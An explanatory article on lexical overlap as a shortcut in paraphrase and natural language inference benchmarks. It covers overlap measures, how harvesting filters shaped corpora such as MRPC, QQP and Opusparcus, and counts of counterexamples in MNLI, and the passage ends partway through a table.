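# Lexical overlap as a shortcut in sentence-pair benchmarks

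## Sentence-pair tasks and how word overlap is measured

Lexical overlap is the degree to which two sentences use the same words, regardless of order. Many benchmarks in natural language processing consist of sentence pairs, each labeled with how the two sentences relate. Overlap became a concern because, in several of these datasets, pairs that share most of their words have one label far more often than any other, so a program that only counts shared words can score fairly well. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built test sets to detect models that rely on overlap, tried to train models not to rely on it, and more recently looked for the same problem in large language models.

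### Two tasks

A sentence-pair task is to label the relation between two sentences. Most work on overlap concerns two such tasks.

Paraphrase identification means deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, which depends partly on how strictly annotators define sameness. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, took their pairs from news articles. One pair was "Charles O. Prince, 53, was named as Mr. Weill's successor" and "Mr. Weill's longtime confidant, Charles O. Prince, 53, was named as his successor". Both judges accepted it as a paraphrase, although only one of the sentences mentions that Prince was a confidant. Liu and Soh (2022), in *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, set a stricter standard, requiring the sentences to differ in form and share the same meaning, so that each follows from the other. Dolan and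 Brockett had considered a similar standard but dropped it because it would have left them with pairs of almost identical strings. Under their looser instruction, two raters agreed on 84 percent of pairs.

In natural language inference (NLI), the task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave crowd workers photo captions and had them write one new caption for each label. The resulting dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction. Later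 studies often merge neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment.

Paraphrase is symmetric but entailment is not, and this affects how to measure overlap. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "Animals are outdoors," but the second sentence does not entail the first.

### Training and test data from one source

A benchmark usually reports accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model labels correctly. The builders collect one set of pairs and split it, so that the model is tested on pairs it did not see in training. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 pairs each for development and testing. No original caption occurs in more than one of the three parts, so a model cannot simply recall the test premises from training. But the captions in all three parts describe the same kind of photograph, and the workers who wrote the hypotheses followed the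 same instructions. Any regularities that this procedure put into the training pairs are therefore in the test pairs as well.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show with a toy example why this is a problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes moved to other corners it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller. Testing only on pictures with that layout could not have shown whether the network used position, shape or pixel count.

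Testing on pairs from another source is more informative, though the results are harder to interpret. Bowman and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence word by word, on SNLI, where it scored 77.6 percent. On SICK, another NLI dataset, it scored 46.7 percent, while the same kind of network trained on SICK scored 71.3 percent. They suspected that the two projects had presented the labelling task to their annotators differently, so the drop alone does not show that the model is at fault. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports a similar decline for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, when the test inferences differed from those in its training set.

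*Generating Training Data with Language Models* (2022) describes the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI) as having a "matched" test set from the same sources as the training data and a "mismatched" one from other sources. However, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, conjecture that the regularities they studied in MNLI come from how crowd workers write hypotheses, whatever the genre. If so, the mismatched set has the same regularities.

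### Measures of overlap

Any measure of word overlap depends on what counts as a word. Most studies ignore capitalization. *Quantifying the Risks of Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity* (2024) also strips punctuation and stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "to". Liu and Soh reduce each word to its dictionary form, so that "met" matches "meet". These choices change the scores, so overlap figures from different papers may not be comparable.

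**Jaccard similarity** is the number of distinct words that occur in both sentences, divided by the number that occur in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The ratio runs from 0 for no common words to 1 for identical vocabularies. Liu and Soh compare "Yesterday, Bob met Tom at the store" with "Tom met Bob yesterday while they were at the store". The sentences share seven of their ten distinct words, which gives 0.7. Their measure, lexical deviation, is one minus this figure, here 0.3. The same ratio can be computed on n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, to capture some word order.

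**The share of hypothesis words found in the premise** is the usual measure of overlap for NLI. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) defines it as |h ∩ p| / |h|, where h is the hypothesis and p the premise. Premises tend to be longer than hypotheses (in SNLI they average 14.1 tokens against 8.3), and Jaccard similarity is lower when the lengths differ. If a premise of fourteen distinct words contains all eight words of a hypothesis, the share is 1.0 but Jaccard similarity is only 0.57. The paper gives examples from both ends of the scale. "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" does not entail "The young man is giving the old man a hug", though the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. "A couple sits in the grass" does entail "People are outside", though they share no words.

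**Cosine similarity of word counts** takes repetition into account. Each sentence becomes a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, recording how often that word occurs. With a(w) and b(w) for the counts of word w in the two sentences,

cos(a, b) = Σ a(w)·b(w) / (√Σ a(w)² · √Σ b(w)²)

For the hug sentences the result is 0.93, below 1 because "man" occurs once in the premise and twice in the hypothesis.

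**Word-level edit distance**, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sentence into the other. Unlike the preceding measures, it depends on word order, and a higher value means less similarity. Dolan and Brockett used it alongside a second distance that ignores order, which counts the insertions and deletions between alphabetical lists of each sentence's distinct words. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) uses Levenshtein distance as a proxy for overlap between premise and hypothesis, and finds that the models' performance tends to fall as overlap falls and as sentences get longer. Since the two trends occur together, it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to overlap alone.

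**PINC**, short for Paraphrase In N-gram Changes, measures how much of a sentence is new. Chen and Dolan, in *Collecting Highly Parallel Data for Paraphrase Evaluation*, designed it to score machine-written paraphrases, where copying the source is a fault. For a source sentence s and a candidate c,

PINC(s, c) = (1/N) Σ (1 − |n-grams(s) ∩ n-grams(c)| / |n-grams(c)|)

with the sum over n from 1 to N, and N = 4 in their work. A score of 0 means that every n-gram in the candidate already occurs in the source. The measure rewards new material and ignores omissions, so exchanging s and c can change the result. Chen and Dolan never meant it to judge meaning, and paired it with a separate score for that.

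### The flights example

The *PAWS* paper (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), which introduces a dataset of paraphrase pairs built to share most of their words, opens with three short phrases. The first is "Flights from New York to Florida". "Flights from Florida to New York" reverses the journey, and "Flights to Florida from NYC" describes the same journey as the first in slightly different words.

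The original phrase has six distinct words: flights, from, new, york, to, florida. The reversed phrase has the same six, so its Jaccard similarity with the original is 6/6, or 1.0. The reworded phrase has five (flights, to, florida, from, nyc), four of which occur in the original. Together the original and reworded phrases use 6 + 5 − 4 = 7 distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 4/7, or about 0.57. Jaccard similarity is therefore higher for the pair with different meanings than for the pair with the same meaning.

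The other measures have the same flaw. The table compares each phrase with the original, which is the premise or source where direction matters. It also includes word position deviation, Liu and Soh's measure of how far the shared words move, with positions scaled from 0 at the start of the sentence to 1 at its end.

| Measure | Reversed journey (different meaning) | Reworded journey (same meaning) |
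|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Share of hypothesis words in premise | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity of word counts | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Word-level edit distance (higher = further apart) | 4 | 5 |
| PINC, N = 4 (higher = further apart) | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Word position deviation (higher = further apart) | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The lower rows are perhaps more surprising, because edit distance, PINC and word position deviation all detect that words have moved, yet they still place the reversed journey closer to the original than the paraphrase. Swapping the phrases "to Florida" and "from NYC" keeps the meaning the same, while swapping only the place names reverses the journey. Measuring how far words have moved therefore helps little without also knowing which words go together.

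Better preprocessing does not fix the word-set measures either. Deleting stopwords makes them worse because it removes "from" and "to", which show the direction of travel. The reversed phrase still scores 1.0, while the reworded one drops to 2/5. Replacing "NYC" with "New York" raises the reworded phrase to 1.0, but this only ties it with the reversed one. *Semantically-informed distance and similarity measures for paraphrase plagiarism identification* (2018) proposes a similar fix, giving credit for related words such as "question" and "query". Its motivating example is a true paraphrase with a Jaccard similarity of only 0.31. This helps with synonyms but cannot distinguish two sentences made of the same words. The mistake also occurs in current systems. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues tested the retrieval of restated mathematics problems.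 They found that models that rely on surface wording rank slightly altered problems that are no longer equivalent above a heavily reworded version of the right one.

### Shortcuts, models and challenge sets

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in a dataset but does not determine it. Word overlap is a shortcut when high-overlap pairs are mostly paraphrases or mostly entailments, since the flights example shows that such pairs can also have the other label. A pair for which the shortcut gives the wrong label is a counterexample. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses "spurious correlation" when a feature is merely correlated with the label, and "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on the feature. Here, a dataset can contain a shortcut that a given model does not use, and a model's actual use of a shortcut is called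 reliance.

A bag-of-words model represents which words occur in a sentence and discards their order. The simplest version represents each word as a list of numbers and adds the lists together. Because sums do not depend on order, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" get identical representations, and the model has to treat them as it would two copies of the same phrase. This is a severe limitation in principle, but it seemed to make little difference to accuracy on SNLI, where the sum-of-words model of Bowman and colleagues scored 75.3 percent, 2.3 points below their LSTM. Both models wrongly predicted entailment when the premise described a German shepherd biting a man and the hypothesis was "A man bit a dog".

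A sum-of-words model can also learn that particular words go with particular labels, so those figures do not show that overlap accounts for the score. Bowman and colleagues came closer to isolating overlap with a classifier that received only word-overlap counts, the difference in length and an n-gram matching score. It reached 50.4 percent accuracy on SNLI, compared with about 33 percent for guessing among three evenly balanced labels. Overlap and length therefore help, but they fall well short of solving the task.

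Since about 2018, developers have trained most of the models in this literature in two stages. They first train a network on a large body of ordinary text, then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on the labelled pairs of one task. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI is the standard example. A fine-tuned model's reliance on overlap may therefore come from the labelled pairs or from the earlier training. People commonly test large language models without any fine-tuning on the task, by asking them the question in words.

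A challenge set is a test set built so that a model relying on a given shortcut must fail on part of it. McCoy and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", which is entailed by "The judge was paid by the actor" but not by "The actor was paid by the judge". The two premises contain the same words, so any measure based on word counts gives both pairs the same value, and a model that relies on such a measure must get one of them wrong. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that ordinary benchmarks usually draw on text corpora and so reflect how often each phenomenon occurs in natural language. Challenge sets give up that property in order to control the data and deliberately include negative cases. A low score on a challenge set therefore does not estimate how often a model errs on everyday text.

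A good score on a sentence-pair benchmark does not show that a model represented the meaning of the sentences if a rule that ignores meaning would have scored about as well. A test set from the same source as the training data does not reveal whether such a rule exists. Whether good scores from current models reflect meaning is still an open question. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed every noun from the pairs in MNLI and tested eight large language models and a fine-tuned encoder. The systems that answered without reasoning first kept between 36 and 72 percent of their above-chance performance.

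## How automatic harvesting chooses the pairs

Researchers build most paraphrase benchmarks by having a program search existing text, such as news reports, tweets or film subtitles, for sentences that might mean the same thing. A dataset built this way is a harvested dataset, whether or not people label the pairs afterwards. A rule that decides which pairs to keep is a candidate filter. These filters cause selection bias, meaning that the pairs in the dataset differ from pairs in general. *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* (Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual result as a tendency towards short examples with relatively high lexical overlap. Shortness and overlap do not always go together, though, and some filters reduce overlap.

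### Why harvesting needs filters

Two sentences picked at random almost never mean the same thing. Suppose each sentence in a collection of a million has ten paraphrases there, which is a generous assumption. Only five million of the roughly 500 billion pairs would then be paraphrases, or one in 100,000. Someone who labelled a random pair every ten seconds, without a break, would find a paraphrase about once every twelve days. This is why Dolan and Brockett looked for pairs only within clusters of related news articles.

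Searching among related sentences helps, but most of the pairs it finds are still not paraphrases. *Towards diverse and contextually anchored paraphrase modeling* (2023), by Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues, used a language model to represent each of almost 400 million Finnish sentences as a list of numbers, and collected the five nearest neighbours of each. The team labelled about 14,500 of these pairs by hand, and 68 percent were not paraphrases. They drew equal numbers of pairs from every band of lexical similarity, so this is not the raw rate, but it gives an idea of how many near neighbours differ in meaning.

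A benchmark also needs non-paraphrases, and random pairs are poor ones because they are too easy to recognise. *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases* (Lan, Qiu and colleagues, 2017) says that useful non-paraphrases, which have similar wording or topic but different meanings, are very difficult to obtain. So a harvesting procedure has to find pairs that look like paraphrases, only some of which are, and the simplest way for a pair to look like one is to share words.

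### From 13 million pairs to 5,801

The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC or MSRP), released in 2005, is the best documented case. Dolan and Brockett gathered news articles from the web over two years, which gave them about 9.5 million sentences in 32,408 clusters of articles. They then narrowed the sentence pairs in stages.

| Stage | What it kept | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing within clusters | Word-level edit distance above 1 and at most 20, with a length ratio above 66%; or both sentences among the first three of their articles, with a length ratio above 50% | 13,127,938 |
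| Known author and wording rules | 5 to 40 words per sentence; at least three shared words; the shorter sentence at least 66.6% as long as the longer; at least eight edits, ignoring word order | 49,375 |
| Classifier | Pairs that a trained classifier rated as likely paraphrases | 20,574 |
| Random draw | A sample for human judges, which became the corpus | 5,801 |
| Human judges | Pairs that the judges found equivalent in meaning | 3,900 (67%) |

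Clusters of that size contain at least 1.39 billion pairs of sentences, so the first-stage rules kept less than 1 percent of them. Much of the next drop, from 13 million pairs to 49,375, was unrelated to wording. Dolan and Brockett wanted to know who had written each sentence, but they could identify the author and copyright holder of only 61,618 articles.

The wording rules require the two sentences to share at least three words and differ by at least eight edits. Dolan and Brockett counted the edits on alphabetical word lists, and set this minimum to remove pairs that differed only in typing errors, British and American spelling, or light editing.

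The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which learns from labelled examples where to draw a boundary between two groups. It learned from 10,000 pairs from other clusters, of which two annotators had marked 2,968 as paraphrases. Its features included the number of shared words, both kinds of edit distance and the sentences' lengths. It also used lists of related words, including 95,422 pairs of forms of the same word and more than 400,000 pairs from a thesaurus and from WordNet, a database that links words to synonyms and broader terms. These lists let the SVM recognise some paraphrases that use different words, but several of its other features favour pairs that share words.

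Dolan and Brockett deliberately set the SVM to accept too many pairs, because they wanted "near-miss" negatives as well as paraphrases. A non-paraphrase reached the judges only if the SVM, which counts shared words, had classified it as a likely paraphrase, so MRPC's negatives look more like paraphrases than non-paraphrases in general do. Paraphrases made up about 30 percent of the SVM's training pairs and 67 percent of the pairs the judges saw, but the comparison is rough because the training pairs had not been through the same rules.

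The use of generic tags in labelling probably favours overlap too. The judges saw these tags in place of some dates, amounts of money and similar items, and Dolan and Brockett restored the original strings before release. Two sentences that gave different dates for the same event could therefore look identical to a judge but differ in the published corpus.

### Running the rules on two pairs

Dolan and Brockett give an example of the near-copies that fill the raw news data, a pair of sentences that plainly mean the same thing. One begins "The euro rose above US$1.18" and continues "the highest price since its January 1999 launch". The other has "$1.18" and "the highest level since its launch in January 1999".

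The Finnish corpus of Kanerva and colleagues has a pair at the other extreme, which translates as "Shockingly childish!" and "Astoundingly immature!". They gave it their top label, for sentences that can replace each other in any reasonable context, though the two sentences share no words in Finnish or in English.

| Rule | Euro pair | "Childish" pair |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level edit distance above 1 and at most 20 | 5, passes | 2, passes |
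| Shorter sentence at least 66.6% as long as the longer | 13 and 14 words, passes | 2 and 2 words, passes |
| 5 to 40 words per sentence | passes | fails |
| At least three shared words | 10, passes | 0, fails |
| At least eight edits, ignoring word order | 5, fails | 4, fails |

The euro pair has five edits, one for each word that occurs in only one of the sentences: "US$1.18" and "price" in one, and "$1.18", "level" and "in" in the other. Moving "launch" adds no edits because the word lists are alphabetical. A footnote in the paper describes the minimum of eight as a word-level Levenshtein distance, and the pair also scores 5 by that measure. Both scores are below the minimum, so MRPC excludes the pair.

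The result for the second pair is odder. Its sentences could hardly have less in common, yet they fail a rule that Dolan and Brockett meant to guarantee diversity. The reason is that the floor is a fixed number. If the two sentences have a and b distinct words and share s of them, the number of edits is

a + b − 2s

MRPC's filters require at least three shared words and at least eight edits, so the two sentences in a pair must total at least 14 words. A five-word sentence passes the length rule but can never get in, because the length ratio limits its partner to seven words. The filters therefore favour long sentences, although harvested data is generally described as short. News sentences are already long, and Lan and colleagues give the average length of an MRPC sentence as 18.9 words.

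Under the rules, two sentences of 19 distinct words each can share between 3 and 15 of them, which by the same formula gives a Jaccard similarity between 0.09 and 0.65. The upper limit of 20 on word-level edit distance does not narrow this range, since replacing every word takes only 19 edits. The limit restricts overlap only for sentences longer than 20 words. Two 40-word sentences, for example, must share at least half their words in the same order.

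The pairs in the finished corpus overlap a good deal. Dolan and Brockett cite another group's measurement of 0.7 for mean lexical overlap. They do not define the measure, but it is probably a share of words in common, since a Jaccard similarity that high would be hard to reconcile with the minimum of eight edits. The rules would have allowed far less overlap, so most of it must come from elsewhere. One source is the news articles themselves, because agencies publish and republish the same articles with small changes. Another is probably the SVM. Dolan and Brockett did not report overlap stage by stage, so how much each contributed is unknown.

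They wrote that the three-word rule had excluded all paraphrases with no words in common, which were in many ways the most interesting ones. They also thought that the corpus was perhaps unsuitable for training, though useful for testing, and that any extraction technique would leave its own bias in the data. They proposed that many research groups each harvest a corpus by a different method, so that people could train on some corpora and test on others. Each corpus would still be biased, but a classifier that had learned the patterns produced by one harvesting method would be less likely to find the same patterns in the test data.

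### Matching by link or by translation

Some later projects found candidate pairs without comparing their words. Lan and colleagues followed 22 English-language news accounts on Twitter, took the web address in each tweet and retrieved other tweets that contained it. Tweets that link to the same article are usually about the same event, whatever words they use.

The raw results still overlapped, because many people repost a tweet by pasting it and adding a hashtag or a comment. Lan and colleagues filtered out these copies by checking whether one tweet contained the other, or whether the two differed only in punctuation or in text from the linked page's title or description. The filter cut the average number of tweets per address from about 206 to 75, lowered mean Jaccard similarity from 0.36 to 0.25, and raised mean PINC, which increases with the share of new n-grams, from 0.62 to 0.76. It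 had the opposite effect from the similarity rules behind MRPC, because it removed near-copies and required no minimum of shared words.

Crowd workers then saw an original sentence with ten candidates and chose the ones with the same meaning. Lan and colleagues took the majority vote of six workers. The corpus has 51,524 labelled pairs, and about a fifth of the test pairs are paraphrases, compared with two thirds in MRPC. One example pairs "CO2 levels mark 'new era' in the world's changing climate" with "CO2 levels haven't been this high for 3 to 5 million years". MRPC's three-word rule would have excluded this pair because the sentences share two words, although the pair passes every other rule.

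To keep the dataset growing without annotators, Lan and colleagues also used a classifier that was trained on the labelled tweets and had n-gram overlap among its features. It extracted 114,025 further pairs, of which about 69 percent were real paraphrases. They gave no overlap figures for these pairs, but a classifier that uses n-gram overlap may well have brought back some of the similarity that the retweet filter had removed.

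Another way to match sentences without comparing their words is to use translations. If two English sentences are both translations of the same French sentence, they probably mean much the same. Researchers call this pivoting. *Open Subtitles Paraphrase Corpus for Six Languages* (Creutz, 2018) applies pivoting to film and television subtitles to build Opusparcus, which covers German, English, Finnish, French, Russian and Swedish. According to the Language Bank of Finland's *Opusparcus* page, the training sets contain millions of automatically ranked pairs, while the development and test sets each have about 1,000 pairs that two annotators accepted.

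For each pair, Opusparcus records how many of the other five languages contain a common translation. The documentation at the Language Bank of Finland gives "Get up, Sam." and "On your feet, Sam." as an example with the maximum of five, though the only word they share is the name. Opusparcus also lists an edit distance for every pair, but the ranking does not use it.

*TaPaCo* (Scherrer, 2020) applies pivoting to Tatoeba, a volunteer database of sentences and translations for language learners. It links sentences that are translations of each other, then counts two sentences in the same language as paraphrases if a chain of these links connects them, even through several languages. This can pair sentences with different meanings. For example, "He is tired" and "She is tired" are paired if the chain passes through Finnish or Turkish, which use one pronoun for both "he" and "she".

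Scherrer then removed sentences that were too similar, first keeping only one from each group that differed just in case, spacing or punctuation. The next step used BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many n-grams two texts share, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Scherrer dropped one of any two sentences that scored above 50. This step cut the collection from 2.8 million sentences to 1.9 million. Some trivial variation remained, such as "He isn't my cousin" and "He's not my cousin". In a manual check of 200 pairs each in English, German and French, more than half the pairs in every language were correct and non-trivial. Less than 10 percent were partial or incorrect matches, and the rest were trivial variants or pairs like the "tired" example.

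### Ranking by confidence

Pivoting pairs sentences without comparing their words, but automatic methods usually produce more pairs than are needed, and the next step is often to keep the ones with the best scores. This scoring can bring overlap back in, as *PARANMT-50M* (Wieting and Gimpel, 2017) shows. Wieting and Gimpel used a machine translation system to translate the Czech half of a large Czech-English collection into English, and paired the output with the existing English sentences. They scored each pair by averaging the word embeddings of each sentence (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) and taking the cosine similarity of the two averages. Two annotators then judged 100 pairs from each of five score ranges.

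| Automatic score | Pairs (millions) | Mean trigram overlap | Strong paraphrases per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 2 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.8 | 0.02 | 15 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.9 | 0.07 | 33 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 14.4 | 0.17 | 56 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 18.0 | 0.35 | 86 |

Pairs with higher scores are more often real paraphrases, but they also share more trigrams, or runs of three words. Keeping only pairs above 0.8 to get clean data would discard the 14.4 million pairs in the band just below, which has half the trigram overlap of the pairs kept. Judging by the sample, about 8 million of the discarded pairs are strong paraphrases. Averaging word embeddings also discards word order, so the reversed journey in the flights example would get a perfect score.

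Kanerva and colleagues met the same difficulty in 2023, although they had set out to avoid it. Their main corpus consists of hand-picked pairs, but they also released pairs chosen automatically from their nearest-neighbour search. They accepted a pair as positive if its lexical similarity was above 0.5 and a classifier was nearly certain it was positive. This gave 500,000 pairs, about 96 percent of them correct. They accepted a pair as negative if its similarity was below 0.1 or the classifier was moderately confident it was negative, which gave about 5 million pairs, about 98 percent correct. The rules that keep the sets accurate also mean that no positive pair has low similarity, while some negatives have almost none. A model trained on both sets could separate those negatives from the positives by lexical similarity alone.

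### Short sentences and overlapping sentences

Harvested pairs are often short, and people sometimes treat this as part of the overlap problem. The available measurements suggest keeping the two apart.

| Dataset | Source | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Opusparcus, 12,000 top-ranked Finnish pairs | Subtitles | 3.6 tokens |
| TaPaCo, 12,000 Finnish pairs | Learners' examples | 5.6 tokens |
| Kanerva and colleagues' hand-selected Finnish pairs | Mostly subtitles | 8.3 tokens |
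| Lan and colleagues' Twitter corpus | Tweets about news | 14.8 words |
| MRPC | News articles | 18.9 words |

Much of this variation comes from the sources. Scherrer notes that Tatoeba's contributors write simple, short example sentences, so TaPaCo's pairs would be short under any filter. Finnish also often uses word endings where English uses separate words, which lowers the Finnish figures relative to the English ones.

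The gap between Opusparcus and the hand-selected pairs is better evidence of the effect of selection, because both come mainly from subtitles. But the hand-selected pairs are not a neutral baseline. Kanerva and colleagues encouraged their annotators to pick passages as long as possible. In the enlarged corpus of 2023, the average length rose to 8.8 tokens, and about 15 percent of the passages run to more than one sentence. *Quantitative Evaluation of Alternative Translations* (2021) explains that the annotators were also told to choose only non-trivial pairs.

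Kanerva and colleagues measured overlap by comparing short runs of characters within words, which suits Finnish because its words change their endings so much. Opusparcus and TaPaCo both tended towards high similarity, while the hand-selected pairs were more evenly spread and included many more with low similarity. However, a footnote reports that when they repeated the Opusparcus analysis with the 480,000 top-ranked pairs instead of 12,000, the average length barely changed but the distribution of similarity became close to flat. They say the reason is hard to tell without manual labels. The ranking may put similar pairs at the top, as Wieting and Gimpel's score does, or more of the lower-ranked pairs may be wrong, since wrong pairs probably share fewer words. The evidence that Opusparcus pairs are short is therefore much firmer than the evidence that they overlap heavily.

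Harvested pairs can also be short when overlap plays no part in choosing them. Schwenk (2018), in *Filtering and Mining Parallel Data in a Joint Multilingual Space*, searched 144 million English and 187 million German news sentences for translations of each other. The method represents sentences from both languages as lists of numbers in a common space and keeps pairs that lie close enough together. The sentences it found averaged 8 words, against 24 in the standard training collections for translation. Schwenk suggests that the method may work badly on long sentences, or that long sentences may be less likely to have an exact translation in the news. The method recovered more than 95 percent of the translation pairs in a shuffled copy of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings with long sentences, which favours the second explanation. But Schwenk had trained the method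 on Europarl, so this was not a hard test.

Schwenk's second explanation probably applies to paraphrases as well. The longer a sentence is, the more details another writer can add, drop or change, so a strict test for equal meaning will reject a larger share of long pairs than short ones. The remaining sentences will therefore be shorter on average, even if the test ignores wording.

Length also affects overlap scores directly. "He is tired" and "She is tired" share two of four distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.5. Changing one word in a sentence of 19 distinct words leaves a similarity of 0.9. A one-word change therefore lowers the score much more in short subtitles than in long news sentences, which is a reason to compare overlap only between pairs of similar length.

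### Where the negative pairs come from

Filters that look for paraphrases can also return too many of them, so the builders have to add non-paraphrases from elsewhere. This happened with Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of more than 400,000 pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, labeled as duplicates or not. Quora explained in its release note that the original sampling had returned many more duplicates than non-duplicates, so it added negatives, including pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. It also warned that the questions were not representative of those people ask on the site.

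Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, looked for traces of this procedure. They gave a classifier none of the questions' text, only three numbers per pair: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second occurs, and how many other questions are paired with both. It correctly labeled 79.6 percent of a test set in which half the pairs were duplicates, beating a classifier that used word overlap and sentence length.

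In Quora's data, two questions that both occur many times tend to be duplicates, while a frequent question paired with a rare one tends not to be. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the negative pairs Quora added brought in questions that appear only a few times, but they could not check this because Quora had not published its full procedure.

They ran the same test on five other datasets. On MRPC it scored 66.7 percent, barely above the 66.5 percent from always giving the more common answer, but MRPC is small and the test cannot detect a bias in wording. SNLI showed a weak effect, even though crowd workers wrote its hypotheses. Some workers had reused the same sentence for many captions, and sentences that recur often are more likely to have the entailment label. Sentences also recur in the Twitter corpus, where some occur almost a hundred times as the first member of a pair, according to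 *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020).

A model can learn such patterns without anyone intending it. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on the text of QQP alone, then paired each of the dataset's 517,970 distinct training questions with itself. Every such pair is a duplicate, but the network gave lower scores to questions that occur only once in the dataset. A question's wording must therefore carry some information about how often it occurs.

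To correct for the bias, they modelled how a builder selects pairs. The builder wants either a duplicate or a non-duplicate, and keeps a pair only if its label matches. Let q be the share of duplicates in the dataset among pairs with a given set of frequency counts, and p the share in the population that the correction aims at. The probability that the builder wanted a duplicate, given those counts, is then

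P(wanted duplicate) = (1 − p)q / ((1 − p)q + p(1 − q))

Each pair gets a weight of one divided by the probability that the builder wanted its label. Suppose half the pairs in the population are duplicates, but among pairs with certain counts the dataset has nine duplicates for every non-duplicate. The formula gives a probability of 0.9 for duplicates and 0.1 for non-duplicates, so each duplicate gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and each non-duplicate gets 1/0.1, or 10. Nine duplicates together now weigh as much as one non-duplicate, so the counts no longer predict the label.

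With these weights, the classifier that saw only the counts fell from 79.6 to 54.4 percent on the QQP test set. A network trained with the weights scored 56.8 percent on MRPC, compared with 51.9 percent for one trained without them. Both scores are below the 67 percent that calling every MRPC pair a paraphrase would get. Some weights were as high as 4,953, so a few pairs can dominate the result.

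The correction assumes that, in the population Zhang and colleagues aim at, a question's frequency has nothing to do with whether it duplicates another. They say they do not know how well this holds for QQP. The same assumption would be false for lexical overlap, because people who restate a sentence usually keep some of its words, so paraphrases share more words on average than unrelated sentences do. Weighting the pairs until overlap no longer predicted the label would remove real evidence about meaning along with the effect of the filters.

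## When overlap predicts the label, and when that is a shortcut

Paraphrases tend to share words, so lexical overlap would predict the label to some extent even in a perfectly sampled dataset. The same holds for NLI, where deleting words from a premise usually leaves a hypothesis that still follows from it. A model is therefore not necessarily wrong to give overlap some weight.

### A test for a shortcut

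Overlap is a shortcut in a dataset if it predicts the label more strongly there than in the language the task is meant to represent, and if counterexamples are too rare to correct a learner. A learner can find out where overlap misleads if the dataset has plenty of counterexamples, even if the dataset exaggerates the link. If counterexamples are just as rare in ordinary language, a model that relies on overlap will seldom make mistakes in use, although it may still be unable to do the task without that cue.

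P(label | overlap) in a dataset may differ from the same probability in the wider population of pairs. A filter that selects pairs only by overlap leaves this probability unchanged. If 60 percent of the pairs at some level of overlap are paraphrases, and a filter discards half the pairs at that level at random, about 60 percent of the rest will still be paraphrases, though there will be only about half as many counterexamples. The probability shifts when selection also depends on the label, as when Quora added non-duplicates from its "related questions", or when a crowd worker writes a sentence to fit a given label.

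Estimating the probability in the wider population requires deciding which pairs the task is meant to cover and labeling a representative sample of them. This takes a lot of labeling because nearly all random pairs are unrelated. Counting counterexamples is much easier, and researchers have done it for both QQP and MNLI.

### Counterexamples in QQP and MNLI

According to the PAWS paper by Zhang and colleagues, QQP has about 1,000 pairs in which both questions contain the same words, each the same number of times. About 80 percent of these are paraphrases, compared with 37 percent of the whole dataset. The other 200 or so are counterexamples, but QQP has 400,000 pairs, so a model that labeled all 1,000 as paraphrases would lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. Training on QQP therefore does very little to teach a model to use word order.

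It is less clear that 80 percent is too high. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, give "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" as a typical pair from QQP, and people who type such questions probably want the same answer. QQP clearly has too few counterexamples among pairs that use the same words the same number of times, but it is uncertain whether it also exaggerates the link between overlap and the label.

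McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI's 392,702 training pairs for those where every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. They also counted two narrower cases, so each row of the table includes the rows below it.

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Not entailment | Share entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All its words occur in the premise | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| It is an unbroken run of words from the premise | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
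| It is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

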